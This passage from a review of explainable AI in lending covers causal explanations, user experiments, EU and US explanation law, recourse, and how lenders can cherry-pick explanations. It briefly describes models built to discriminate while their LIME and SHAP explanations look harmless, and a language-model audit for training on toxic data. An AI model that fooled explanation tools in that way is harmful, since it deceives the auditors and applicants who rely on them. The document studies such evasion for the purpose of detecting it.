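Watson and colleagues also show that using a causal graph can change the list of minimal changes. For a 23-year-old applicant, the list included being 34 and having a different savings category when no graph was used, but being 24 was enough with a graph because a change in age also affected other features. However, they assumed the graph and its equations for illustration, and set the threshold to zero, so a change could qualify even if it rarely reversed the prediction.

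*Responsibility* turns such changes into a score for one prediction. If k is the smallest number of other features that must change before changing feature i reverses the prediction, the responsibility of i is

1/(1 + k).

No combination of the other changes may reverse the prediction on its own. A feature that can never become decisive in this way scores zero.

In example A, missing collateral is decisive without any other change, so its responsibility is 1. The earlier default becomes decisive once the applicant has a higher income, and low income and high debts each become decisive once the default is removed. The scores are (1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2). In example B they are (0, 1), because self-employment becomes decisive only after changing the missing accounts has already reversed the result.

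Responsibility connects scores with counterfactuals and feature sets, because 1 + k is the size of the smallest contrastive explanation that contains the feature. In example A, the contrastive explanations are {1}, {2,3} and {2,4}. Because contrastive and abductive explanations are dual, a feature has zero responsibility exactly when it is irrelevant. Responsibility therefore meets the standard that SHAP's critics set.

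Formal feature attribution, which counts how many abductive explanations contain a feature, gives the same scores as responsibility in example A, but only by coincidence. In the variant with nine interchangeable debt records, it ranks low income far above the earlier default, whereas responsibility still gives both 1/2 and gives each record 1/10. Responsibility's weakness is that it depends only on the smallest contrastive explanation for each feature. In the original example A, it gives low income and the earlier default the same score, although the default appears in twice as many contrastive explanations.

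### Causes inside a network

Two neural networks could both produce the table for example A, one by first computing "x3 and x4" and the other in a different way. Their abductive explanations, counterfactuals and SHAP scores would be identical, because these depend only on inputs and outputs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends causal explanation to a network's internal parts, so the two networks can be told apart.

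Causal abstraction treats the network as a detailed causal model whose variables are its units, and a proposed algorithm as a simpler causal model. An *alignment* matches each variable in the algorithm with a separate group of units and includes a rule for translating the group's values into the variable's value. It ignores any remaining units. The algorithm is a *constructive abstraction* of the network if, for every network intervention that has a translation, intervening on the network and then translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and then applying it to the algorithm.

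An *interchange intervention* tests this. A researcher runs the network on a base input, but sets one group of units to the values they take on a second input, the source. Suppose the proposed algorithm for example A computes y = "x3 and x4" and then "x1 and (x2 or y)". Let the base be (1,0,0,1) and the source (0,0,1,1). Both applicants get the loan. If y is taken from the source, however, the algorithm refuses the base applicant, because x1 = 1 and y = 1. If the network also switches to a refusal, this is good evidence that these units carry y, since neither input leads to a refusal by itself.

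Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the method on a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. They designed a network by hand to follow this algorithm, and their code confirmed that the network and the algorithm agree under every interchange intervention. In a network trained on the same task, the algorithm is not apparent from the weights, but earlier work found it by looking at combinations of units instead of single units.

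Large networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so Geiger and colleagues allow approximate abstraction. One measure of it is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the analysis of language models' internals as a search for such approximations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* showed that more than one algorithm can match the same network perfectly.

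Geiger and colleagues describe many existing methods as special cases:

| Method | Description as causal abstraction |
|---|---|
| LIME | An algorithm with only an input and an output, tested near the instance |
| Integrated gradients | A way to compute an interchange intervention, with the source's activations as the baseline |
| Mediation analysis | A chain from the input through a group of units to the output |
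| Activation patching | An interchange intervention |
| Ablation, which disables units | An algorithm with a switch that turns the units off |
| Sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as many features, few of them active at once | An approximate translation into new variables |
| Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to activations | An intervention that needs no source input |

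Some of these connections are weak. LIME fits a causal account only because giving a model an input counts as an intervention, and Geiger and colleagues stress that LIME reveals nothing about the steps between input and output. Ablation can show that a network uses a concept, but not how. Steering can produce activations that no input would cause, so a researcher may learn to control a network without learning how it reasons.

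### Unknown graphs and questions that need none

The most practical objection is that people rarely know the causal graph of the world. Karimi concedes that several graphs can fit the same data, that hidden common causes can mislead, and that the data required grows exponentially with the number of variables. Small errors in the graph also matter. If earning the degree had also added £8,000 to the applicant's debts, the score would have been 48 and the bank would still have refused, but a graph missing the arrow from degree to debt would give the wrong answer.

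Karimi recommends approximate causal models, arguing that a change in circumstances usually alters one mechanism and leaves the rest intact. Karimi also reports a deeper objection, that people's explanations cannot always be written as equations. For instance, people may ask what would have happened if a reasonable person had acted differently.

The objection about unknown causal graphs does not apply to a model's own workings. Geiger and colleagues point out that we already know all the low-level causal facts about a neural network, and that the difficulty is understanding them.

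Some questions can be answered without a causal graph of the world. Anyone with example A's table can check that missing collateral and an earlier default guarantee a refusal, without knowing whether low income causes debt. Watson and colleagues defend non-causal uses of necessity and sufficiency as common and legitimate, in reply to a paper that calls them "incorrect and misleading". Karimi accepts that correlations may be enough to detect patterns, biases or anomalies.

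Nearly every explanation of a model is causal in the sense that it concerns what the model would return for other inputs. A defender of the thesis could also call the question about collateral causal in this sense, but the label would not help anyone choose among explanations.

### A unification without causal models

In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) proposes a framework that unifies methods by how people produce and read explanations. In it, an analyst interprets evidence about a system and gives an account of it to a recipient, who interprets that account. The framework divides this process into operations with five roles.

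| Role | Counterfactual explanation | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Data interpretation | Which facts could change, and how | What the features mean, and which population serves as background |
| Model interpretation | Only if the method reads the model's internals | Only if the method reads the model's internals |
| Output interpretation | The model's predictions for the actual and altered inputs | The prediction to be explained |
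| Post-hoc analysis | The search for an altered input | The calculation of the scores |
| Aggregation | The chosen input, with its assumptions | A chart or ranked list |

Each claim has a record of its source, the operation that produced it, the earlier claims it depends on, its scope, its assumptions and its limitations. This record can reveal gaps that are not clear from a method's name. For example, it shows whether a rule comes from the model itself or from a simpler model fitted to imitate it.

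GFGE doesn't require a causal model, but Zhong warns that a person may not be able to make a change that would alter a prediction. For the applicant without a degree, the record should show whether anyone has evidence about the degree's effect on income. A causal model could supply the missing answer, whereas GFGE only provides a place to record it.

Zhong alone assigned the roles, and compared the framework with two others on only three chosen methods. No one else repeated the exercise, and there was no study with users. Zhong does not claim that explanations fitting the framework are faithful or easy to understand. The five roles are also broad enough that most methods would probably fit them, so the fit is weak evidence that the methods have much in common.

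## Which explanations help people decide: the experimental evidence

Only an experiment can show that an explanation helps people, even if a proof has shown that it is correct. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose measuring an explanation by how much it improves performance on a stated decision task. To state the task, a researcher lists the possible actions and states of the world, gives each state a probability, and scores each action in each state.

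### Three values of an explanation

Suppose half of all loan applicants repay, and a loan officer predicts whether each applicant will, scoring 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The average scores below are invented.

| Who predicts | Average score |
|---|---|
| An ideal reasoner who knows only that half repay | 0.50 |
| Officers without the explanation | 0.70 |
| Officers with the explanation | 0.73 |
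| An ideal reasoner who sees the applicants' features | 0.80 |

The ideal reasoner knows exactly how the features relate to repayment and always chooses the best action. Guo and colleagues define three values:

- The *theoretic value* is the most that anyone could gain from the features, here 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30.
- The *human-complementary value* is the part of that gain which people's own decisions do not already capture, here 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10.
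- The *behavioural value* is the improvement that the explanation actually causes, here 0.73 − 0.70 = 0.03.

Strictly, the baseline for the human-complementary value is the score of an ideal reasoner who sees only the officers' decisions. This equals the officers' own score if they are right more often than not whichever way they decide.

The theoretic value depends on the task, not the explanation, so a researcher can estimate it before recruiting participants. If it is close to zero, the task is a poor test of any explanation.

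Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the features and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation. A program computes the explanation from the features and the prediction, so two applicants who match on both also get the same explanation. Therefore

Pr[repays | features, prediction, explanation] = Pr[repays | features, prediction],

and the best action stays the same. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has all the model's inputs.

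This proof assumes that the reasoner knows how the model behaves. An auditor may not know which model they are facing. The explanation then depends on the unknown model as well as on the features and the prediction, so it can inform even an ideal auditor. In example B, the paperwork check, learning that {2} is an abductive explanation reduced the possible models from eight to three.

An explanation can help someone decide about a loan or a patient only by making up for human limits. Guo and colleagues describe two. Some people miss part of the information in the features, and an explanation may be easier for them to use than the features themselves. Others form sound beliefs but act on them poorly, and an explanation may help them judge whether the prediction is right. Someone who has no idea how the features or the predictions relate to the truth can't benefit unless the explanation states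 how likely the prediction is to be correct.

### Real and random heatmaps

Guo and colleagues used these definitions to reanalyse two earlier experiments. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine in one experiment and whether book and beer reviews were positive in the other. The table shows how much each explanation changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Explanation | Change | 95% interval |
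|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap of important words | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap of random words | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds of highlighting | 0 to +1 | All include zero |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds of highlighting | −2 to 0 | One excludes zero |

The exception for beer reviews was highlighting that supported both possible answers, which made participants slightly less accurate.

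The framework explains the difference between the tasks. People are bad at spotting fake reviews, and their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. Because people are good at telling whether a review is positive, the highlighted words added almost nothing to what their own decisions already conveyed. Guo and colleagues point out that researchers could have predicted this from a small pilot without explanations.

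The random heatmaps contain no information about the model's reasons, yet they produced about 70% of the gain from real heatmaps, and the two intervals overlap. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully or trust the AI more. Eiband and colleagues found a similar result for trust with food recommendations. Comparing an explanation only with no explanation therefore cannot show that its content helped, and few experiments include a random version.

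### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either result, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give this question less attention.

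That advice goes further than the evidence supports. The analysis compares experiments that used explanations with experiments that did not, but the two groups also differ in their tasks and participants. It also treats all explanations alike, so the effects of helpful and harmful kinds could cancel out.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical experiment gave people little chance to learn. Participants saw a median of 30 cases, usually in a single session with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten papers included feedback.

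| Conditions with explanations | Effect sizes | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

This fits the theory, because feedback teaches people how predictions and explanations relate to the truth, which Guo and colleagues' uninformed person doesn't know. But none of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment, and the result with feedback is compatible with no benefit. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that test the idea directly.

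Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and code 420 papers on generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes. Contrary to the 2024 result, people gained more from working with AI, compared with working alone, when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This finding is exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. Because the analysis excluded simple predictive models, most of these explanations were probably text written by the AI, not SHAP scores or counterfactuals.

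### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from two randomized experiments led by ETH Zurich and reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In one, 48 Siemens factory workers each checked 200 images of electronic products for defects. In the other, 113 American radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw a score from an AI, and one group in each experiment also saw a heatmap of the regions behind the score, so any difference between the groups came from the heatmap.

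| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on images with a fault or lesion and the accuracy on images without one. Heatmaps cut the workers' average error by about two thirds and the radiologists' by about a fifth. Neither group took significantly longer with them. The AI alone reached 95.6% on the products and 82.2% on the X-rays. Both groups did slightly better than the AI with heatmaps and worse without them.

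Several things could explain why these heatmaps helped when so many explanations have not. The participants were experts doing familiar work, whereas many experiments use online workers, who gained less from AI than other participants in the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The factory workers could also check the explanation in seconds, because the heatmap showed them where to look and a picture of a faultless product showed them what should be there. A heatmap may add less for someone judging a short beer review, who has already read every word it could highlight.

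Senoner and colleagues did not test random heatmaps, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing any heatmap, whatever it highlighted. That can't fully explain the factory workers' results, because a display that only made people trust the AI more would not have helped them overrule it when it was wrong. The radiologists' results are more consistent with increased trust, since they followed the AI more often when it was right and somewhat more often when it was wrong. A lesion is also harder to confirm by looking again than a missing component.

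Experiments on explanations measure at least four outcomes: whether people make better decisions, whether they rely on the AI at the right times, whether they can predict what the model will do, and whether they can find its faults. Success on one does not guarantee success on another.

### Better estimates of prices and salaries

An *interval counterfactual* gives a range for each feature instead of a single altered input. For the bank that subtracts debts from twice the income and requires at least 50, a point counterfactual might be an income of 35 with debts of 20. An interval counterfactual might be any income from 35 to 45 with any debts from 10 to 20.

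Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested explanations with 236 participants who estimated house prices. Everyone saw the AI's prediction. One group got no explanation, and the others got interval counterfactuals, point counterfactuals or feature importance scores. Only the interval group had a significantly smaller error than the group with no explanation.

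The differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant, although Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are clearly superior. The difference between point counterfactuals and no explanation narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08), so the experiment gives some reason to offer intervals but little reason to dismiss point counterfactuals. Intervals have a theoretical advantage, because a range that guarantees the new prediction covers many inputs instead of one.

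Similar cases can also help people make estimates, if they know how to adjust for the differences. Suppose a comparable house sold for $500,000 but is 500 square feet smaller than the target house. At $20 per square foot, the adjusted price is $510,000. This *linear adjustment* fails if extra space adds less value in larger houses. *Comparables XAI* therefore changes the comparable house into the target house in steps, ideally one feature at a time, and tracks the model's prediction at each step.

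In its main experiment, 330 participants estimated house prices or salaries by giving a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. They saw comparable cases in one of four forms: alone, with a line fitted through them, with linear adjustments, or with step-by-step adjustments. The step-by-step form led to smaller errors and narrower ranges than the other three, which did not differ significantly from each other. Errors were smaller with two comparable cases than with one, but rose again with a fourth.

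The experiment shows how to present comparable cases but not whether they are better than no explanation, because all four groups saw them. Some users in an earlier round found the steps overwhelming. A property valuer raised a more basic objection, that the houses in the intermediate steps do not exist and have no market price. This is harmless when explaining the model, which returns a prediction for any input, but when estimating a real price, the accuracy of each step depends on the accuracy of the model.

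### Relying on the AI at the right times

Appropriate reliance means following correct predictions and overruling wrong ones, but many experiments measure only how often people follow the AI. In the last part of Röber and colleagues' experiment, participants chose between the AI's estimate and their own. Those who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the AI's estimate significantly more often than those who had seen no explanation. Participants' own estimates usually had larger errors, so choosing the AI's was often wise, but this measure does not show whether they chose it when it was more accurate. The effect also disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house.

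Some experimental evidence supports using examples as explanations. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes an experiment by Valerie Chen and colleagues on income prediction and short-text classification. Showing similar cases was the only type of explanation that improved participants' overall performance; highlighting important features did not. A similar case with the wrong label or an odd prediction gives people a reason to doubt the AI, whereas a chart of feature scores looks much the same whether the prediction is right or wrong.

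Greater confidence is not evidence of better reliance. In the fraud-detection study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, conditional SHAP scores made reviewers more confident without reliably making them more accurate. The radiologists' results give similar reason for caution. To test whether an explanation improves reliance, experimenters have to include enough wrong predictions and report separately how people responded to them.

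### Predicting what the model will do

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested whether feature scores help people predict a model's output. Each of the 335 participants worked with one of three datasets, on wine, forests or incomes, with five features per case. One group saw signed scores, which show whether each feature counted for or against a class. Another saw only the sizes of the scores that supported the prediction, and a third saw no scores. In each session, participants practised on ten cases with feedback, then predicted the model's answer in 36 test trials. The two groups with scores saw them in half of these trials.

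With the explanation on screen, people who saw signed scores did significantly better than people who saw none, and marginally better than people who saw only the scores' sizes. This is a weak test of understanding because the efficiency condition lets a reader recover the prediction by adding the SHAP scores to the average output, without knowing anything about how the model works. Participants did roughly this by comparing the bars on each side.

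The trials without explanations are more convincing. People who had practised with either kind of score still did better than people who had never seen one, although the pattern varied between datasets. They had apparently learned something about the model that they could apply to new cases. The study excluded 165 recruits who failed the comprehension questions, so the result applies only to people who can read such charts.

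When the scores were signed, everyone in the experiment added them up. When only their sizes were shown, 22% to 35% of test sessions fitted a strategy that ignored the scores, and a few fitted one that looked for patterns in the scores while ignoring the feature values. Showing only sizes makes a chart simpler, but it also removes information people need to work out how to use it.

Counterfactuals have mixed results on this outcome. In an experiment on blood alcohol levels that Kenny and colleagues summarize, participants learned from examples and then predicted the answers for new cases. They were right 63.6% of the time after training with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with neither. But Röber and colleagues found that no explanation helped people predict the AI's house prices. Their participants had to predict an exact amount from ten features, which is much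 harder than the blood alcohol task of choosing between two classes from five features.

Explanations can also help people anticipate what a machine will do while it is operating. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, studied explanations based on concepts instead of input features. MIT News gives the example of a car that announces "approaching pedestrians" when it senses people on a crossing, and says the purpose is to help people anticipate the car's mistakes. A safety driver has no time to read a chart of scores, so the form of the explanation may matter as much as its content.

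### Finding faults in a model

Someone looking for faults needs to learn about the model itself, and this is the case where an explanation can inform even an ideal reasoner. Guo and colleagues set up an audit in which the task was to tell whether a small language model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanation described which of the model's internal features, found by a sparse autoencoder, were most active for a given text.

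The first three features gave an ideal reasoner nearly all the useful information. The "auditor" in the test was another language model, Qwen3-14B, not a person. Its accuracy did not improve with one or two features, and rose by 2 percentage points with three, 3 with four and 4 with five, so it failed to use most of the information it had.

We can infer little about human auditors from this result. Even for Qwen3-14B, the comparison is confounded, because only the instructions that came with the features told it to act as a security analyst. That difference can't explain why accuracy rose with the number of features, but it could affect every comparison with the version that had no explanation.

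An experiment with 70 healthcare professionals is more relevant to people who improve models. As Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley describe it, participants changed a model's training data and retrained it, using one of three dashboards. One described the data and its quality problems, one showed SHAP scores and rules that approximated the model, and one combined the two. Participants with the combined dashboard produced the most accurate models, and those with only scores and rules produced the least accurate. This makes sense if the faults were in the data, since a SHAP score shows that a model relies on a feature but not that the feature was recorded badly. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show how much any dashboard helped.

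### Metrics and models in place of people

Most explanation methods are never tested this way. Röber and colleagues cite a count in which only 7% of papers proposing a counterfactual method included any user testing. Researchers more often use *proxy metrics*, which a program can compute without human participants. These metrics measure properties such as how short an explanation is, how closely it matches the model and how little it changes when the input changes slightly. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications on proxy metrics and sorted the metrics into 41 groups.

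A proxy metric is enough when it measures the property the user wants. For example, a solver can prove that an abductive explanation guarantees a prediction, so no experiment is needed to confirm it. But a metric cannot show that a loan officer will make better decisions with that explanation. A counterfactual that changes the fewest features may be impossible to act on. Faithfulness doesn't determine whether an explanation helps either, since Jacovi and Goldberg imagine highlights that improve decisions while misdescribing the model.

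A newer shortcut is to use language models as participants. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley gave 14 models adapted versions of five human experiments. For four of them, they checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people did. For the fifth, they checked whether the models' answers, like people's, showed less willingness to follow advice that required larger changes. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

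That figure is less impressive than it looks, because three of the five experiments compared only three conditions. Of the six ways to rank three conditions, three have a correlation of at least 0.5 with any given ranking, so random guessing would reach 0.5 half of the time. The human rankings are also uncertain. In the blood alcohol experiment, for example, the three groups were only a few points apart.

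Some failures were also systematic. Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet both had a correlation of −0.5 on the dashboards for improving a model. On a text-classification task that Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley left out of their main results, the models did so well unaided that explanations could improve their performance very little. This problem will grow as models improve, because explanations help people by making up for their limits, and a stand-in for a person must share those limits. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley recommend using language models to choose which explanations to test on people, but not to replace those tests.

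Bin Rawshan and colleagues build human limits into their simulated users, which remember past cases imperfectly and follow one of the strategies the team observed in real participants. The simulation closely matched the participants' accuracy across the experiment's conditions, and did so better than standard machine-learning models. But the team had fitted the simulation to those same participants, so the match does not show that it would predict how people respond to a new kind of explanation. They, too, recommend the simulation only for forming hypotheses.

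### The evidence for each purpose

None of the experiments above tested abductive explanations, even though these have the strongest logical guarantees. The table therefore separates claims supported by experiments from claims that follow from a definition.

| Purpose | Explanation with the best support | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding more accurately in visual inspection | Heatmaps that an expert can check | Fairly strong: two randomized experiments with professionals, but no random heatmaps for comparison |
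| Estimating a price or salary | Comparable cases with step-by-step adjustments; interval counterfactuals | Moderate: one experiment each, and no group without comparable cases in the first |
| Knowing when to overrule the AI | Heatmaps for product defects; similar cases | Mixed: heatmaps helped factory workers but not radiologists |
| Predicting the model's output | Signed feature scores, with practice and feedback | Moderate: 335 people and three datasets, but only five features |
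| Predicting the model's output after training | Counterfactuals | Weak: a small gain in one experiment and none in another |
| Finding and correcting faults | Model explanations combined with information about the data | Weak: one experiment with 70 professionals and no group without explanations |
| Auditing a network's internals | Descriptions of internal features | Very weak: a language model stood in for the auditor |
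| Knowing which features guarantee a prediction | Abductive explanations | Proof that the guarantee holds, but no experiment here on whether people use it well |

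## Explanations owed to people affected by a decision

A lender's developers and loan officers all benefit from an accurate explanation of the model, but the lender and a refused applicant may want different things. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls a setting *adversarial* when the giver and the receiver of an explanation have opposing interests. A lender that expects an applicant to use an explanation against it has a reason to choose one that reveals little.

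An applicant who is refused a loan may want an explanation in order to get the refusal reversed (*contestation*) or to get a loan next time (*recourse*). Applicants seeking recourse accept the refusal as correct and try to change something about their own situation, while those contesting it suspect that the lender made a mistake. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that the two aims need different counterfactuals. "With a higher income, you would have got the loan" helps with recourse, while "if you were white, you would have got the loan" is a reason to contest. Applicants can't easily change most of the features that a lender must not use, such as race, so a single counterfactual will rarely serve both aims.

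### Legal duties to explain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, Article 22(3) lets the person demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

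In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what that phrase requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The scoring company told the customer only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the company should disclose its formula, the customer's value for each factor and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule.

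The EU court set a different standard, summarized in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

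Counterfactuals fit the remark about different data, but a single counterfactual may not meet the whole duty, since the nearest one in example A mentions only collateral. Either the full list of contrastive explanations or the rule itself would cover all the data used. An abductive explanation can leave out data that the model used, such as self-employment in example B. SHAP scores with conditional averaging fit worst, because they can be nonzero for data that the model never used.

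Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the decision's main elements. An abductive explanation or a short list of scores could supply the main elements that come from the model, but neither describes the system's role, such as whether a loan officer could overrule it.

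The right applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include assessing loan applications. The rules for these uses were due in August 2026, but Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported a plan to postpone them. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) gives 2 December 2027 as the latest date under the proposal. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the EU has since published the final law, which replaces the Commission's flexible timetable with fixed dates. The proposed delay covered the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. The right may therefore already apply, or it may have no effect until the classification rules apply.

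In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. Feature scores suit this duty well, but the official commentary accepts more than one way to choose the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed.

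The bank that subtracts debts from twice the income refuses the applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 20. Compared with the average applicant, this applicant loses 20 points on income and 5 on debts. Suppose instead that the comparison is with applicants who only just pass, and that they have an income of 30 and debts of 10 on average. Debts are then the only reason for the refusal. Either explanation would be acceptable under the commentary, and neither has to include what would reverse the refusal.

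### Recourse and its costs

The nearest counterfactual can be useless as advice. Huang and Grote imagine telling a rejected job applicant that they would have got an interview if they had been three years younger. A method can exclude features that people can't change, such as age, but its advice may still fail if changing one fact also changes another.

The same applicant has 40 points and needs 50. Measured by the total change in income and debt, the nearest successful application has an income of £35,000 and the same debts. Suppose the applicant can raise their income by £1,000 for every three months of evening classes, or pay off £500 of debt a month. Reaching the higher income then seems to take 15 months, while paying off £10,000 of debt takes 20. But suppose the applicant has to borrow £1,000 in fees for each £1,000 of extra income.

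| Plan | Months | Income | Debts | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income by 5, as advised | 15 | 35 | 25 | 45 | Refuse |
| Raise income by 10 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 50 | Grant |
| Pay off debts of 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 50 | Grant |

An applicant who followed the advice would spend 15 months studying and be refused again. Huang and Grote describe a 2021 proposal by Karimi and colleagues to search for the actions that take the least effort instead of the nearest input, using a causal model to predict the actions' side effects. In this case, the search would recommend paying off the debts. For someone who could pay off only £250 a month, that would take 40 months, so the classes would be quicker. Lenders rarely know such details about an applicant, which is a reason to offer several options.

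Advice can also help an applicant get a loan by raising their score without making them more likely to repay, which defeats the lender's purpose. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, say that recourse should change both the decision and the outcome being predicted, so that the applicant gets the loan and repays it.

### What it takes to overturn a decision

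Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways a loan refusal can be wrong. It is *normatively* wrong if the applicant would have repaid, and *epistemically* wrong if the applicant's true features justify a loan by the lender's own standard. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 90%. If 95% of people with this applicant's features repay, but the model estimates 80%, the refusal is epistemically wrong even if this applicant would have defaulted.

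They prove that common explanations, even when combined with correct intuitions, reveal only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the bank would have accepted an almost identical applicant, and we know that the two should get the same decision. One of the decisions must be wrong, but it could be the acceptance. LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. If its scores imply that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval, the model's estimates are probably wrong somewhere nearby, but every decision could still be right.

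This result concerns mistakes about who will repay, and Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical grounds for contesting a decision. A counterfactual can be direct evidence of discrimination. If changing only the applicant's race would have reversed the refusal, the refusal depended on race, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Huang and Grote argue that applicants should be able to rely on such a counterfactual even when it isn't the nearest one. They require only enough evidence to trigger a review, which is less than would be needed to overturn the decision.

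For mistakes about repayment, Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence:

- **Conflicting models.** Suppose the bank trains ten equally well-supported models by the same process, and seven refuse the applicant while three accept. Whichever answer is correct, a model picked at random from this process has at least about a 30% chance of getting it wrong.
- **Wrong data.** The applicant shows that the bank's records are mistaken and that the corrected values would reverse the decision.
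- **New evidence.** The applicant supplies facts that the model never considered, as a student accused of cheating might produce earlier drafts.

An applicant has the strongest case against a bank's refusal when the data was wrong. Conflicting models seem to justify a review more than a reversal, since a refusal with a 30% chance of error may still be correct. New evidence usually leads to a negotiation, because the bank has no model that can take it into account.

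Explanations can still help an applicant decide which records to challenge. In example A, the contrastive explanations show that disproving the earlier default would help only if the applicant also corrected the record of their income or debts. But an applicant can only find a mistake by seeing the records. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whose bank recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual might happen to mention that ratio, but it would be simpler for the bank to show every applicant its records.

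Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people a right to all this evidence, partly because Article 22(3) lets them express their point of view. That reading is plausible for wrong data and new evidence, but more ambitious for conflicting models, since the bank would have to train models it does not otherwise need.

### How a lender can choose the explanation that suits it

In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) used counterfactual algorithms to work out how one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset could have got a loan. Eight algorithms each gave a different answer, and a ninth found none. The text mentions ten algorithms, but the results table lists only these nine.

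| Algorithm | Features changed, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| SEDC | 1 (bank account) |
| DiCE | 1 (other investments) |
| CBR | 2 (bank account, time at current address) |
| NICE, four versions | 4, 5, 7 and 8 |
| WIT | 14 |

Every feature, including sex, appears in at least one answer but not in all of them. A lender could therefore include or avoid any feature by switching algorithms. It could also change an algorithm's settings, or rerun one that uses random numbers until it liked the result. The answers would all still be technically correct. Goethals and colleagues suggest that a lender might choose among them to avoid liability, promote its own beliefs or raise profits.

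Lenders can also manipulate the model. Slack and colleagues, cited by Goethals and colleagues, built models that discriminate while their LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. This works because both methods test the model on artificial inputs, and a lender can build a model that behaves differently on those than on real applicants.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking in terms of a lender's *specification*, which consists of the models and explanation methods the lender considers and a rule for ranking the results. The lender *cherry-picks* if it reports any explanation other than the top-ranked one. The definition does not include intent, so a lender that reports the first result it finds could also be cherry-picking.

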